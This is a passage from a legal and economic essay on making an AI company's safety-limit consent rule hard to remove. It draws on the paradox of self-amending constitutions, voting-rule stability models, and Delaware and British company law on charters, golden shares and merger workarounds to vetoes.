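The contradiction claim has lasted longer. The usual reply, which Hart gave and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz took up in *Mind* in 1972, is that the two amendment rules are in force at different times. The old section 88 governs until the new one takes effect, so the two don't contradict each other, just as "the shop is open" at noon doesn't contradict "the shop is closed" at midnight. The philosopher Eugenio Bulygin makes the same point by distinguishing two successive constitutions, with "the constitution" meaning the earlier one in line 1 of the argument and the later one in line 3.

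Ross did not accept this, and *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) traces the disagreement to his logic. In that logic, premises determine their conclusion instantaneously, so it cannot handle a term like "the constitution", whose meaning changes with time. This limitation looks like a reason to use a richer logic, but it is a weak reason to conclude that the Danes cannot change section 88.

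Ratti raises a better objection. The reply from time assumes that the new rule replaces the old one, but that assumption is not in the three lines above. Replacement requires either a general principle that later rules prevail over earlier ones or words in the new rule that repeal the old one. Without either, both rules belong to the later constitution and they do conflict.

Suppose Northmere's three bodies all approve a new clause that lets any two of them loosen the risk limits, but they forget to delete the old clause requiring all three consents. The directors will say that the later clause prevails. The trustees can answer that nobody has repealed the old one. An amendment to a consent rule should therefore name the provision it replaces and say when the replacement takes effect.

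More radically, Suber is willing to grant Ross the contradiction but denies that it matters. Following Hart's general theory of law, he holds that the highest rule in a legal system is law because people accept and use it, not because another rule gives it authority. A self-amended rule can therefore be valid even if no consistent deduction leads to it, as long as it gains the necessary acceptance.

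This fits practice. Legislatures and voters have many times used amending clauses to change those same clauses, and courts have not treated the results as void for inconsistency. It also explains how a legal system gets started. As Suber notes, Raz accepted that some legal rules justify themselves, especially in a territory's first constitution, which has no earlier constitution to authorise it.

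But acceptance can validate too much. Suber concedes that a new amending clause adopted by the wrong procedure can also become valid law if people accept it, although that would not be self-amendment. In an Oxford doctoral thesis that develops Hart's account, Barczentewicz (2019) likewise finds that law can change without meeting any earlier legal condition, because its ultimate rules are customs. Courts have accepted such changes after coups, as when judges in Pakistan in 1958 and in Uganda in 1966 recognised governments that had taken power in breach of the constitution.

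It is also unclear whose acceptance counts. Suber finds that Hart relies on officials alone in some passages, relies on ordinary citizens in others, and requires both in still others. The difference matters when officials accept a change that the public rejects. Suber's theory is the most convincing account of why self-amendment works, but it is little help in predicting whether a disputed change will count.

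### Can a lawmaker bind its successors?

Suber treats Ross's puzzle as a special case of an older puzzle about whether an all-powerful being can irrevocably limit its own power. Either answer implies a limit, because a being that can do this would no longer be all-powerful once it did, and a being that can't is not all-powerful to begin with.

Hart used this comparison in *The Concept of Law* (1961) to separate two ideas that people confuse when they call a parliament all-powerful:

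- **Continuing** power belongs to every parliament at every moment. No parliament can reduce it, so any attempt to bind a later parliament fails.
- **Self-embracing** power includes power over itself. A parliament that has it can give some of it up for good, and later parliaments then have less.

Each idea is coherent, but no parliament can have both kinds of power over the same subject. Hart thought that we cannot use logic to determine which kind a particular parliament has. That depends on the rule that the country's courts and officials accept, and he took the British Parliament to have continuing power.

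Intermediate arrangements are possible too. A parliament may be unable to give up its power to legislate on a subject but able to change the procedure for doing so, which is roughly what the courts held in *Trethowan*. A. V. Dicey, the Victorian constitutional lawyer who popularized the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty, thought that a parliament could also abdicate, provided that it gave up its power completely and left another sovereign in its place.

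Whether a lawmaker should bind its successors is a different question. Suber argues that irrevocable rules give their makers more freedom by taking it from the people who come after them. If each generation is to have as much freedom as it can without taking any from the others, nobody should be able to make a rule unchangeable.

The argument is an objection to a clause that forbids any loosening of a safety framework forever. It is much weaker against a consent rule, because future directors can still loosen the limits if the trustees and the committee agree. It regains some force if one of those bodies stops working or refuses every request, because a consent requirement that nobody can satisfy is effectively a permanent ban.

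### What the paradox means for a company

Ross's problem arises at the top of a legal system, where no written rule remains to authorise a change. A company's charter is nowhere near the top. Suppose Northmere's charter says that the risk limits can be loosened only with three consents, and the company lawfully amends it to require two. The reasoning runs:

1. The company statute says that a charter may be amended by a certain procedure.
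2. Northmere has followed that procedure, and any further steps that its charter validly adds, to adopt the new requirement.
3. Therefore the new requirement is valid.

The conclusion contradicts the old charter, but the new charter is valid because of the statute, which has not changed, rather than because of the old charter's requirement. The statute serves the same purpose as Ross's unwritten rule, with the advantage that a lawyer can look it up. Someone who accepts everything Ross said about section 88 can therefore still accept a charter clause that controls its own amendment.

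Hart's distinction is more useful to a company than the paradox. In the News Corporation case, the court in effect started from the view that a board's power over its own policies is continuing. Whether a parliament's power is continuing may depend on what officials accept, but for a board it depends on statutes and court decisions, including Delaware's limits on binding later boards.

The paradox also arises for the state constitution, which gives the legislature its power to write and rewrite the company statute. In Delaware, two successive legislatures can amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote of each house, without a referendum. If they used that procedure to change the procedure itself, Ross's argument would apply in full. In practice, Delaware's courts would almost certainly accept the change, which is the kind of answer Suber would give.

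Courts can face the same problem. *The Exceptional Role of Courts in the Constitutional Order* argues that judges must sometimes rule on the validity of the order that gives them their authority, and calls this "a kind of bootstrapping". Futility Closet (2016), a website of historical curiosities, recounts a small example from England in 1954. The High Court of Chivalry, which had not sat for centuries, received a complaint that a theatre was using Manchester city council's coat of arms. The court first had to decide whether it still existed. It ruled that it did, and then found for the council.

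A dispute over a consent rule is very unlikely to reach that level. The trustees of an AI company have more reason to worry that a judge will read the clause narrowly, or that nobody will be entitled to sue, than that the clause is logically impossible.

### Voting rules that survive their own vote

A logically sound and legally valid rule can still fail to last if the people with the power to change it want to. In the economics paper *Choosing How to Choose* (2000; final version 2004), Barbera and Jackson asked which voting rules a group would keep if it could use each rule to vote on replacing it.

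In their model, *n* people vote on whether to keep the status quo or change it. A voting rule is a number *s*, and the change passes if at least *s* people support it. A rule is **self-stable** if, for every alternative rule *s*′, fewer than *s* people strictly prefer *s*′ to *s*:

#{*i* : *U*ᵢ(*s*′) > *U*ᵢ(*s*)} < *s* for every *s*′ ≠ *s*

Here *U*ᵢ(*s*) is the benefit that person *i* expects from rule *s*, and # means "the number of people for whom this is true". People choose the rule before they know how they will vote on a particular change, but each person knows how likely they are to support one. They get a benefit of 1 if the group's decision matches their view and 0 if it doesn't.

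Northmere's seven-member board can illustrate how a majority might abandon majority rule. Suppose for now that the board decides alone and needs four votes to loosen a limit or change the voting rule. Five cautious directors each have a 10 per cent chance of supporting any given proposal to loosen a limit, and two eager directors each have a 90 per cent chance. All seven decide independently.

A cautious director has a reason to prefer requiring five votes instead of four. The two rules give different results only when exactly four directors support a proposal. Both eager directors will almost certainly be among those four, so only about two of the five cautious directors will be. In that situation, a cautious director is therefore more likely to oppose the proposal than to support it.

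| Directors supporting a loosening | Chance that a given cautious director is one of them | What that director would want |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | The proposal fails |
| 4 | 40% | The proposal fails |
| 5 | 60% | The proposal passes |
| 6 | 80% | The proposal passes |

The best rule for a cautious director therefore requires five votes. All five cautious directors prefer it to the present rule, and four votes are enough to adopt it, so majority rule is not self-stable. The five-vote rule is self-stable because the cautious directors do not want to change it again, and the two eager directors, who would like a lower threshold, are three votes short.

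If the board instead had five eager directors and two cautious ones, the majority would lower the threshold to three, and three of the seven directors could then loosen a limit. How long a voting rule lasts can therefore depend on who is on the board.

Barbera and Jackson prove that if everyone in a group with an odd number of members is equally likely to support change, majority rule is the only self-stable rule, even if that likelihood is very low. Each member is more likely to be on the larger side of any split, and so wants the larger side to win. But if members differ in how likely they are to support change, a group with three or more types of voter may have no self-stable rule. In their five-person example, the voters would lower the threshold from four votes to three and then to two, after which two of them could raise it back to three.

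A group can avoid such instability by using one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. Barbera and Jackson write the two thresholds as a pair (*s*, *S*), which is self-stable if fewer than *S* people prefer any other rule to *s*. On the board with five cautious directors, majority rule would survive if changing the voting rule required six votes, because only five directors want a change. Majority rule for ordinary decisions is always self-stable if changing it requires unanimity.

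A high voting threshold is unsafe if a lower one can change it. Until 2000, California required two-thirds of those voting to approve local school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a statewide ballot initiative. That year Proposition 39 reduced the threshold to 55 per cent. The measure passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote, too little to approve a school bond even under the new rule.

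Northmere's original consent rule had the same flaw. The model helps explain why the flaw matters most when a particular decision is at stake. If the same threshold governs both decisions and rule changes, people who know which decision they want gain nothing by changing the threshold first. A group large enough to change it could win the vote anyway, and a smaller group can do neither. But if changing the rule is easier than making the decision it protects, a group that can't win the decision may still be able to change the rule first.

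The model is a limited guide to companies because it counts every vote equally, so it cannot represent a trust whose refusal outweighs seven directors. The paper also does not claim that self-stability makes a rule good, and it does not, since a reckless board might have a self-stable rule.

### Refusing a first change for fear of the next

People in this model compare two rules without considering whether the new rule will soon be replaced by a third. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin focus on that question in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In their model, people look ahead, and today's decision also determines who will have the power to decide tomorrow.

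One of their examples is a country ruled by an elite. The elite would be better off under a constitutional monarchy than under absolute rule, but a constitutional monarchy would give power to the middle class, which prefers full democracy and would introduce it. The elite likes democracy least of the three. So if the elite cares enough about the future, it keeps absolute rule, even though both groups would prefer a constitutional monarchy to it.

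Northmere's trustees could find themselves in a similar position. Suppose the model clause is in force and binding, and the safety committee has become obstructive. Someone proposes an amendment that would allow every protected change with the consent of any two of the three bodies. The trustees like it because they and the board could then overrule the committee. But once the amendment passed, four directors could install friendly committee members, and the board and committee could then remove the trust's veto without the trustees' consent.

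Suppose a year under the present clause is worth 5 to the trustees, a year under the two-body rule is worth 6, and a year without a veto is worth nothing. If the directors need a year to act, the amendment brings the trustees 6 once and nothing afterwards. Let *β*, between 0 and 1, be the weight the trustees give each year compared with the year before. Refusing is worth 5 + 5*β* + 5*β*² + …, or 5/(1 − *β*), which is more than 6 whenever *β* is greater than one-sixth. Only trustees who care very little about the future, or who don't foresee the second step, would agree to the amendment.

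The trustees' refusal would protect the risk limits, but it would also block a reform they want. The drafter can avoid this conflict by keeping the three-consent requirement for any change to the clause itself and letting two bodies approve only minor corrections to the limits, such as spelling. The directors could not then use the first change to obtain the second, and the trustees would have less reason to refuse the reform.

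## Choosing the legal document that holds the rule

Northmere's model clause is in a policy the board adopted by resolution. The company could instead put the same words into its bylaws, a contract, its charter or the terms of a special share, and the choice determines who can delete them. Several of these options depend on stockholders, so suppose that one founder owns 55 per cent of Northmere's shares and has no seat on the board, the trust or the safety committee.

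| Where the rule sits | Who can change it alone | What it costs to set up | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board policy | The board | One board vote | Quick to adopt and to correct |
| Committee mandate | The board | One board vote, and finding members | Named people have to study each change |
| Bylaws | The stockholders, and usually the board too | One vote of either | Outranks board policies |
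| Contract | Neither party | Negotiation, and probably a share for the trust | Needs no stockholder vote and outlasts the directors who signed it |
| Charter | Neither the board nor the stockholders | A board resolution, a stockholder vote and a state filing | Can lawfully limit the board's powers |
| Special share class | Nobody, because the holder has a vote too | The same as the charter, or less if the charter already lets the board create such shares | State law gives the holder a vote on losing its rights |
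| Statute | The legislature | Persuading a legislature | The company cannot repeal it |

### Board policies and committee mandates

A board that writes a self-protecting clause into its own policy is trying to bind later boards as well as itself. Delaware's Supreme Court refused to allow this in a takeover case, *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro* (Holland, 1998).

In August 1998 Mentor Graphics made a hostile offer for Quickturn, a rival that made systems for checking chip designs, and set out to replace its directors. The directors responded by changing Quickturn's poison pill so that, if stockholders elected a new majority, the new board could not remove the pill for six months if doing so would help a buyer who had backed its election.

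The court held this invalid. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's company statute, any limit on the board's authority has to be in the charter, and Quickturn's charter contained none. The six-month rule restricted the new directors only on the sale of the company, but the court considered a sale fundamentally important to stockholders. Holland added that a contract cannot require directors to act in a way that limits their fiduciary duties of loyalty and care.

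Northmere's trustees would struggle to argue that a safety framework covers a narrower subject than the sale of the company, because an AI developer's risk limits determine whether it may release its main product. Northmere's clause also has no end date, while Quickturn's lasted six months. The News Corporation case would help the trustees more, because Chandler let the investors' contract claim proceed despite *Quickturn*. But the promise in that case would have given a vote to the stockholders, who elect the board, whereas Northmere's clause gives a veto to outsiders.

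A committee mandate is no stronger. Under section 141(c)(2), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board committee consists of directors. Northmere's safety committee has no directors on it, so it can't exercise the board's powers under that section. A committee of directors could, but only as far as the board's resolution or the bylaws allow, and it could not amend the bylaws to protect its own position. A committee can still be useful for examining a proposed change, but its mandate is a poor place to put a veto over the board, because the board wrote the mandate.

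### Bylaws

Section 109(a) of the Delaware Code (*Bylaws*, 2023, on FindLaw) gives voting stockholders power over the bylaws once the company has received payment for any of its stock. Northmere's charter gives the board the same power, but under the section the stockholders keep theirs. Either four directors or the founder alone could therefore delete a consent rule from the bylaws.

Northmere could amend its charter to take this power away from the board. The directors would then need the founder's help, but a rule in the bylaws might still be invalid. Section 109(b) requires bylaws to be consistent with the law and the charter, and section 141(a) mentions only exceptions to the board's authority that are made in the statute or the charter. In 2008 Delaware's Supreme Court relied on *Quickturn* to find that a proposed bylaw violated section 141(a).

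Bylaws are a safer place for rules about how the board itself votes. Section 141(b) lets bylaws require more than a majority of the directors present, so a Northmere bylaw could require six of seven votes to loosen a risk limit. But if four directors can still amend the bylaws, they can first lower that requirement to four votes.

### Contracts after the Moelis case

A contract looks attractive because neither party can normally change it alone. The litigation over Moelis & Company, an investment bank, concerned whether a Delaware company can use a contract to give someone else a veto over its board.

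In April 2014, the day before its shares began trading publicly, the bank signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required the board to get his written consent before taking 18 kinds of action. These included issuing shares above a certain amount, adopting the annual budget, appointing senior officers and amending the charter or bylaws. A stockholder sued in March 2023, when Moelis owned about 6.5 per cent of the equity and had 40.4 per cent of the votes.

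In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, a Court of Chancery decision, Laster (2024) separated commercial contracts from contracts about a company's internal governance, and held that only governance contracts have to satisfy section 141(a). This answered the company's argument that every contract restricts a board, as a valid loan agreement does when it forbids dividends. Moelis's agreement was a governance contract because it had no underlying commercial deal and the board could not end it. Its 18 consent rights together covered nearly everything a board does, so they were invalid. Calling them vetoes made no difference to Laster, since a person who can block every decision is in effect managing the company.

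He left open whether a shorter list of consent rights could be valid. Northmere's trustees could therefore argue that a veto over a single policy leaves the board in charge of everything else.

Delaware's legislature responded within months. Section 122(18), in the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter, took effect on 1 August 2024. Despite section 141(a), it allows a company to agree by contract with current or prospective stockholders to obtain the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies" before taking specified actions. An essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) objected that the amendment revolutionised company law and would undermine long-term investment. The amendment is useful for a consent rule because it gives contractual vetoes a clear legal basis.

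The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Court of Chancery's Moelis decision on 20 January 2026, a date recorded in a later Delaware Courts opinion, because the stockholder had sued too late. It held that the consent rights were voidable, meaning valid until a court sets them aside, rather than void from the start. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) explains that the rights were voidable because a charter amendment could lawfully have created them. A challenge to a voidable term can come too late. The stockholder's claim arose when the parties signed the agreement in 2014, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026), and he waited almost nine years to sue.

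The court expressly declined to decide whether the consent rights were valid, as the law firm Akin points out in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute*. A company with an older agreement may therefore still want to know whether section 122(18) covers it. Akin describes the 2024 amendments as not retroactive. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, the law firm Baker Donelson considers them retroactive except for lawsuits that had ended or were pending when they took effect. The disagreement does not matter for a contract signed today.

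Four details of section 122(18) affect how Northmere should use it:

- **The trust needs shares.** The section covers contracts with stockholders, prospective stockholders and beneficial owners of stock in that capacity. A trust with no connection to the shares would have to defend its veto under section 141(a).
- **The safety committee should be a party too.** The contract can require the committee's consent even if the committee owns nothing. But if only the company and the trust sign, those two can later agree to delete the committee's veto.
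- **The charter still outranks the contract.** No term is enforceable against the company to the extent that it contradicts the charter. A general charter provision empowering the board to set policy does not create a contradiction, because the section says so. A new charter provision that forbids outside vetoes over safety policy probably would.
- **Winning in court may bring only money.** The section leaves remedies to the law that governs the contract. Damages would do little for trustees who wanted to stop a release.

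Because the charter outranks the contract, four directors and the founder could first amend the charter to forbid the veto and then loosen the limits. The contract can prohibit such an amendment, since the section lets a company promise not to take specified actions. It is less certain that a court would block an amendment that the board and the stockholders had approved, even if the contract prohibited it.

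### The charter

Delaware law most clearly allows limits on the board when they are in the charter. Section 102(b)(1), in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, lets a charter limit and regulate the powers of the directors and the stockholders if the limits do not conflict with state law. Section 102(d) lets most charter terms depend on outside facts, including a decision by "any person or body", if the charter explains clearly how those facts affect the terms.

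Northmere's charter could therefore bar the board from loosening a risk limit until the trust has approved the change. The charter could refer to sections 3 to 6 of the safety framework adopted on a stated date, as later changed with the three consents, without reproducing them, and leave the other sections to the board. A charter can give some decisions to people other than directors. Laster cites a 1966 decision in which Delaware's Supreme Court upheld a charter provision that let a company's general counsel resolve board deadlocks.

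That power may come with duties, because section 141(a) imposes the board's duties on anyone the charter empowers to exercise the board's powers. A bare veto may not count as exercising those powers, but trustees would be wise to ask for protection before accepting one. Section 102(b)(7) allows a charter to shield people who exercise the board's powers, as well as directors, from some claims for damages.

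To amend the charter under section 242(b)(1), in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, the board must adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. The holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it, and the company must file it with the state. Before the company has received payment for any stock, a majority of the directors can usually amend the charter without a stockholder vote. A founder who wants a consent rule in the charter should put it there before investors arrive.

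Section 242(b)(4) is a form of double entrenchment. If a charter requires a larger vote of directors or stockholders than the statute does, changing or repealing that requirement takes the same larger vote. Suppose Northmere's charter says that six of its seven directors must approve any loosening of the limits. Under section 242(b)(4), six directors must also approve any amendment to that provision. Without that section, four directors and the founder could amend the charter to replace "six" with "four", and the same four directors could then loosen the limits. A similar rule would have stopped California voters from lowering the threshold for school bonds in 2000 with a majority smaller than the threshold itself.

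The protection applies only to votes of the board, the stockholders and holders of other voting securities, so it does not cover an outside trust's consent. A charter clause that requires the trust's consent must therefore say that repealing the clause also requires that consent. Even then, a court would have to accept that a body with no shares can block a charter amendment. Opponents would cite section 242(a), which lets a company amend its charter in as many respects as it likes. The protection also covers only the provision that requires the larger vote. If the definition of "risk limit" is in a different article, four directors and the founder might be able to change it without the larger vote.

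A charter commitment without an outside veto lasts only as long as the people with the votes want to keep it. Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to benefit society as well as its owners. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, the company had to pursue a material positive impact on society and the environment, have an outsider assess its performance every year and publish a report.

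In May 2024 xAI dropped its public benefit corporation status. The public learned of the change only the following year, when CNBC reported it from state filings (summarised in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*). Musk controlled the company, so the people who wanted to end the commitment had the votes to do so. Northmere's founder has a similar advantage. She can vote for an amendment, and under section 141(k) the holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove directors who refuse to propose it.

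### A special share for the trust

Northmere can avoid much of this uncertainty by making the trust a stockholder. It could create a new class of stock with one share, give that share a vote on any protected change, and issue it to the trust. Laster suggested such a "golden share" as a lawful way for Moelis to get many of the rights that his contract could not give him. If a charter already lets the board create preferred shares and set their terms, the board can create the golden share without a new stockholder vote, and the share's terms become part of the charter.

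Section 242(b)(2) then protects the trust's veto. Whether or not the charter grants them a separate vote, the holders of a class may vote separately on any charter amendment that would adversely change the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of their shares. Because the trust would own the whole class, an amendment to delete its veto would fail without the trustees' approval, even if all seven directors and the founder supported it. The company cannot change this law, just as the New South Wales legislature could not change the Colonial Laws Validity Act, which protected the referendum requirement.

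The holders also have a separate vote on increasing the number of authorised shares in their class. This stops the board from creating more golden shares and giving them to its allies. A charter can waive that vote, so Northmere's should authorise exactly one golden share and contain no waiver.

Courts read the list of protected rights narrowly. In 2022, Fox Corporation's board proposed a charter amendment to protect officers from some claims for damages. Holders of a class of shares with almost no voting rights argued that losing the ability to sue entitled them to a class vote. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the argument in a 2024 opinion because the ability to sue was not a power, preference or special right of that class. Northmere should therefore write the veto into the terms of the trust's share. If the veto were in a separate article headed "AI safety", the directors could argue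 that deleting it changed a company rule but not the share's rights.

The model clause requires consent "beforehand", which suits changes to the safety framework because no statute prescribes the order of approval. But section 242(b)(1) requires the board to act on a charter amendment before the stockholders vote. Laster noted that it is unclear whether a charter can require one stockholder's approval before the board acts on a matter with a prescribed sequence, such as a merger, but that a properly drafted class vote would work. The trust's share should therefore carry a vote on charter amendments that takes place after the board's resolution, when the veto is just as effective.

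OpenAI's Class N shares and Anthropic's Class T shares are special classes of this general kind, but they carry different rights from Northmere's golden share.

### How British law protects the procedure

A British company's articles of association serve as both charter and bylaws. Stockholders, called members, can normally amend them by a special resolution, which needs three-quarters of the votes. *Companies Act 2006, Section 22* (2006) allows the articles to make specified provisions harder to amend than that. *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association*, a guide from the law firm Myerson, lists a third party's consent as one possible condition for amendment.

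Section 22 does not automatically protect the entrenching provision, so the drafter should include it among the specified provisions. Even then, all the members acting together can amend an entrenched provision, and so can a court with power to alter the articles. If Northmere were British and the trust owned no shares, the members could delete the trust's veto by a unanimous vote. Owning one share would prevent this, because a unanimous vote would then require the trust's agreement.

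As written, the Act lets a company add an entrenched provision only when the company is formed or when every member agrees. But the official text marks section 22 as only partly in force, so a drafter should check which of its requirements apply.

Rights attached to a class of shares have stronger protection. Under *Companies Act 2006, Section 630* (2006), a company must follow any procedure in its articles for varying them. If the articles have none, the company needs either written consent from the holders of three-quarters of the class by nominal value or a special resolution passed at a separate meeting of the class.

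Section 630(5) closes the two-step route by treating any amendment of the procedure for varying class rights, or the insertion of a new procedure, as a variation of those rights. Suppose a British Northmere gave the trust a golden share but said nothing in its articles about varying class rights. The other members could not insert an article letting the board vary those rights and then use it to remove the veto, because the insertion would need the trust's consent. Under section 630(6), abolishing a right also counts as varying it.

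Australia's *Corporations Act 2001* (AustLII, 2001) has a similar provision. Where a company's constitution sets out a procedure for varying class rights, section 246B allows the company to change that procedure only by following it. The British and Australian laws both settle expressly whether the procedure protects itself, a question Hungary's constitution left open to argument. A Delaware drafter can copy the British sentence into the terms of the golden share for extra clarity, although section 242(b)(2) already provides the vote.

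### A legal duty to publish or to obtain consent

Legislation could protect a consent rule better than any company document, because the directors, trustees and stockholders could not repeal it even if they all agreed. California's SB 53 does not do this. It gives a company 30 days after making a material change to publish and explain it, so critics may not learn about the change until it is already in force.

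A duty to obtain consent would require the other bodies to approve a change before it is made. California's lawmakers had reasons to prefer publication. A legislature that required consent would have to decide which bodies qualify, who appoints them and what happens when they disagree. Requiring consent would also slow urgent corrections. Publication costs less and works for companies with very different structures.

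### What each document does for Northmere

The table below applies the earlier headcount to the full model clause in each place. Every case assumes that the founder owns 55 per cent of the shares and that the board can replace the safety committee's members, so the committee never adds to the count.

| Where the clause sits | Easiest lawful route to looser limits | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Board policy or committee mandate | Four directors delete the clause and then loosen the limits | 4 |
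| Bylaws that the board can amend | The same four directors do both | 4 |
| Bylaws that only stockholders can amend | The founder deletes the clause and four directors loosen the limits | 5 |
| Contract with the trust as a stockholder | Four directors and the founder amend the charter to forbid the veto | 5, or 7 if a court enforces a ban on such an amendment |
| Charter, with no share for the trust | Four directors and the founder delete the clause | 5, or 7 if a court accepts an outsider's veto over the charter |
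| Charter, with a golden share for the trust | Four directors and three trustees approve the change directly | 7 |

The middle rows are weaker than the figure of five suggests, because the founder can replace the directors. A route that needs her and four directors may therefore depend on her alone. Only a veto that survives a charter amendment stops her, and the golden share is the most reliable way to get one.

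Northmere should therefore put the consent rule in the charter and make the trust's veto a right of its golden share. The golden share also needs a vote on mergers, since a merger can change share rights without an ordinary charter amendment. The safety committee's consent would be weaker than the trust's unless the committee had its own share or another secure right. The detailed limits can stay in the framework, where the company can improve them with the three consents and without a stockholder meeting. A contract can add promises that do not belong in a charter, such as a duty to give the trustees test results before they vote.

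## Closing the routes around the clause: mergers, conversions and transfers

The golden share raised Northmere's count to seven, but that count holds only if people who want looser limits amend the charter. They could merge the company instead. Section 251 of the Delaware Code, *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations*, lets two Delaware companies combine into one. The merger agreement determines which charter the surviving company will have and what happens to everyone's shares. The boards approve the agreement, and a majority of the voting stock must then adopt it, but section 251 gives no class of shares a separate vote.

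Four directors could therefore set up a shell, a company with no business, and give it a charter without a golden share. With the founder's vote, they could then merge Northmere into it. The same staff would continue building the same models, but these five people would have removed the trust's veto.

Delaware companies have used such routes against investors for decades. Most of them held preferred stock, which carries special rights, such as being paid before ordinary (common) stockholders, and often a veto to protect those rights.

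### Why a merger can get past a veto

Delaware courts require anyone who claims that a class of shares has a veto to point to words that clearly grant it. Lawyers used to call this strict construction. In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*, Veasey (1998), the state's chief justice, dropped that term but kept the rule that stock preferences must be "clearly expressed and will not be presumed". Delaware courts require similar clarity in clauses that call for an unusually large vote, and in 2022 the Court of Chancery took the same approach to an investor's consent right in a limited liability company.

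Under the other doctrine, independent legal significance, a company that follows one section of the statute need not also satisfy a different section that would have blocked the same result. In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.*, Fioravanti (2024), a judge of the Court of Chancery, illustrated the doctrine with two cases. In 1936 Delaware's Supreme Court struck down a charter amendment that cancelled dividends a company already owed to its preferred stockholders. In 1940 the court let another company cancel such dividends through a merger.

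Together, the doctrines leave a gap in many vetoes. Companies amend their charters under section 242 and merge under section 251, so a veto over amendments does not apply to a merger unless the charter clearly extends it to mergers. This is true even if the merger has exactly the same effect as an amendment the veto would block.

The law professors William Bratton and Michael Wachter object that Delaware law deprives preferred stockholders of the benefit of their bargain. Strine, then head of the Court of Chancery, replied that the expectations Bratton and Wachter want to protect are not in the written contract. That reply is harsh on investors whose lawyers missed the gap, but it is more difficult to fault when applied to a consent rule written today, because the drafter can look up the wording the courts require and include it.

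### Warner and Avatex: what the merger words change

The two leading cases concerned similar vetoes, and the difference in wording decided them.

| | Warner's Series B stock (1989) | Avatex's First Series stock (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Who claimed the veto | Chris-Craft and its subsidiary BHC | Elliott Associates and other investors |
| What needed a two-thirds vote of the holders | To "amend, alter or repeal" charter provisions in a way that harmed them | "Amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", if it materially harmed them |
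| The merger | A subsidiary of Time merges into Warner | Avatex merges into its own shell, Xetava |
| What the holders would receive | Preferred stock in Time | Common stock in Xetava |
| Did they get a vote? | No | Yes |

Time had bought about half of Warner's common stock for $70 a share and planned to acquire the rest through the merger. For the purposes of the ruling, the companies accepted that the exchange of preferred stock would harm Chris-Craft. In *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries*, Allen (1989), then head of the Court of Chancery, nevertheless found that the harm did not come from an amendment:

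1. The merger itself would turn the Series B shares into Time shares, under section 251.
2. Warner would amend its charter to remove shares that no longer existed, which was only housekeeping.
3. The veto covered harmful amendments, and this amendment harmed nobody.

Chris-Craft also relied on a broader clause, which required a vote to "alter or change" the preferred stock's rights. Allen noticed that this wording closely followed section 242(b)(2), which gives no vote on mergers. Another clause in the charter gave the Series B holders a vote on some mergers, so the drafters knew how to mention mergers when they wanted to. Naming mergers in one clause can therefore weaken a veto in another clause that does not name them.

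Avatex created Xetava on 13 April 1998 and announced the merger the next day. After the merger, Xetava would take the Avatex name. The preferred stockholders would receive about 73 per cent of Xetava's common stock and lose their special rights. They argued that the company was so weak that all its value already belonged to them.

The trial court followed Allen's reasoning, but the Supreme Court reversed because of the added words about mergers. Avatex argued that those words covered only mergers in which the company survived with an amended charter. Veasey replied that they also included "consolidation", in which every old company disappears into a new one and no old charter is left to amend. The drafters must therefore have meant to cover deals that repeal the charter by eliminating it altogether.

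The opinion ends with advice for drafters. A veto over "amendment, alteration or repeal" gives no vote on a merger. Adding "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" gives a vote when a merger removes the charter's protections and so harms the holders. A clause can also go further and require a vote on every merger. (OpenAI's documents use a variant of the middle form, "by way of merger or otherwise".)

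Adding "or otherwise" to a clause is not enough to make it cover mergers. In a 1992 case, the clause covered harmful changes made "by amendment" to the charter "or otherwise", and the Court of Chancery held that it did not apply to a merger because it never mentioned one. Northmere's first model clause has a similar weakness. It covers "anything that would, in one step or several" repeal the clause. Most readers would take that to include a merger, but the trustees would be relying on general wording in a court that has repeatedly asked for mergers to be named specifically.

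Even the middle form can fail. Fioravanti describes a 2019 case in which the charter used the words from Avatex, yet the court found that the deal, as structured, did not amend, alter or repeal the protected provisions. A clause that requires a vote on every merger avoids that argument.

### Benchmark: a merger with the company's own subsidiary

Benchmark Capital, a venture capital firm, invested $25 million in the credit card company Juniper Financial in 2000. A Canadian bank, CIBC, invested $145 million the next year and took control. CIBC's preferred stock ranked above Benchmark's, so the charter gave the junior holders a vote on anything that would "materially adversely change" their rights, and another before Juniper could authorise or issue new shares senior to theirs.

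In 2002 Juniper needed another $50 million, and only CIBC would provide it, in return for new senior shares. Juniper considered creating these shares by amending its charter, but realised that the junior holders could vote to block the amendment. It decided instead to merge with a subsidiary set up for the purpose. Juniper would survive with a rewritten charter, and the old junior shares would become new junior shares with weaker rights. In a liquidation, the amount due to the junior holders ahead of the common stockholders would fall from about $115 million to $15 million. Once CIBC had invested, the junior holders' stake would fall from about 29 per cent to 7 per cent.

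In *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague*, Noble (2002), a judge of the Court of Chancery, refused Benchmark's request for an injunction, and the Supreme Court later affirmed his decision. He read the clause about adverse changes as Allen had read Warner's, because its wording followed section 242. The clause about senior shares did not resemble section 242, and he called Benchmark's argument about it "appealing and rational". He still rejected the argument because that clause did not mention mergers either, while the one next to it did.

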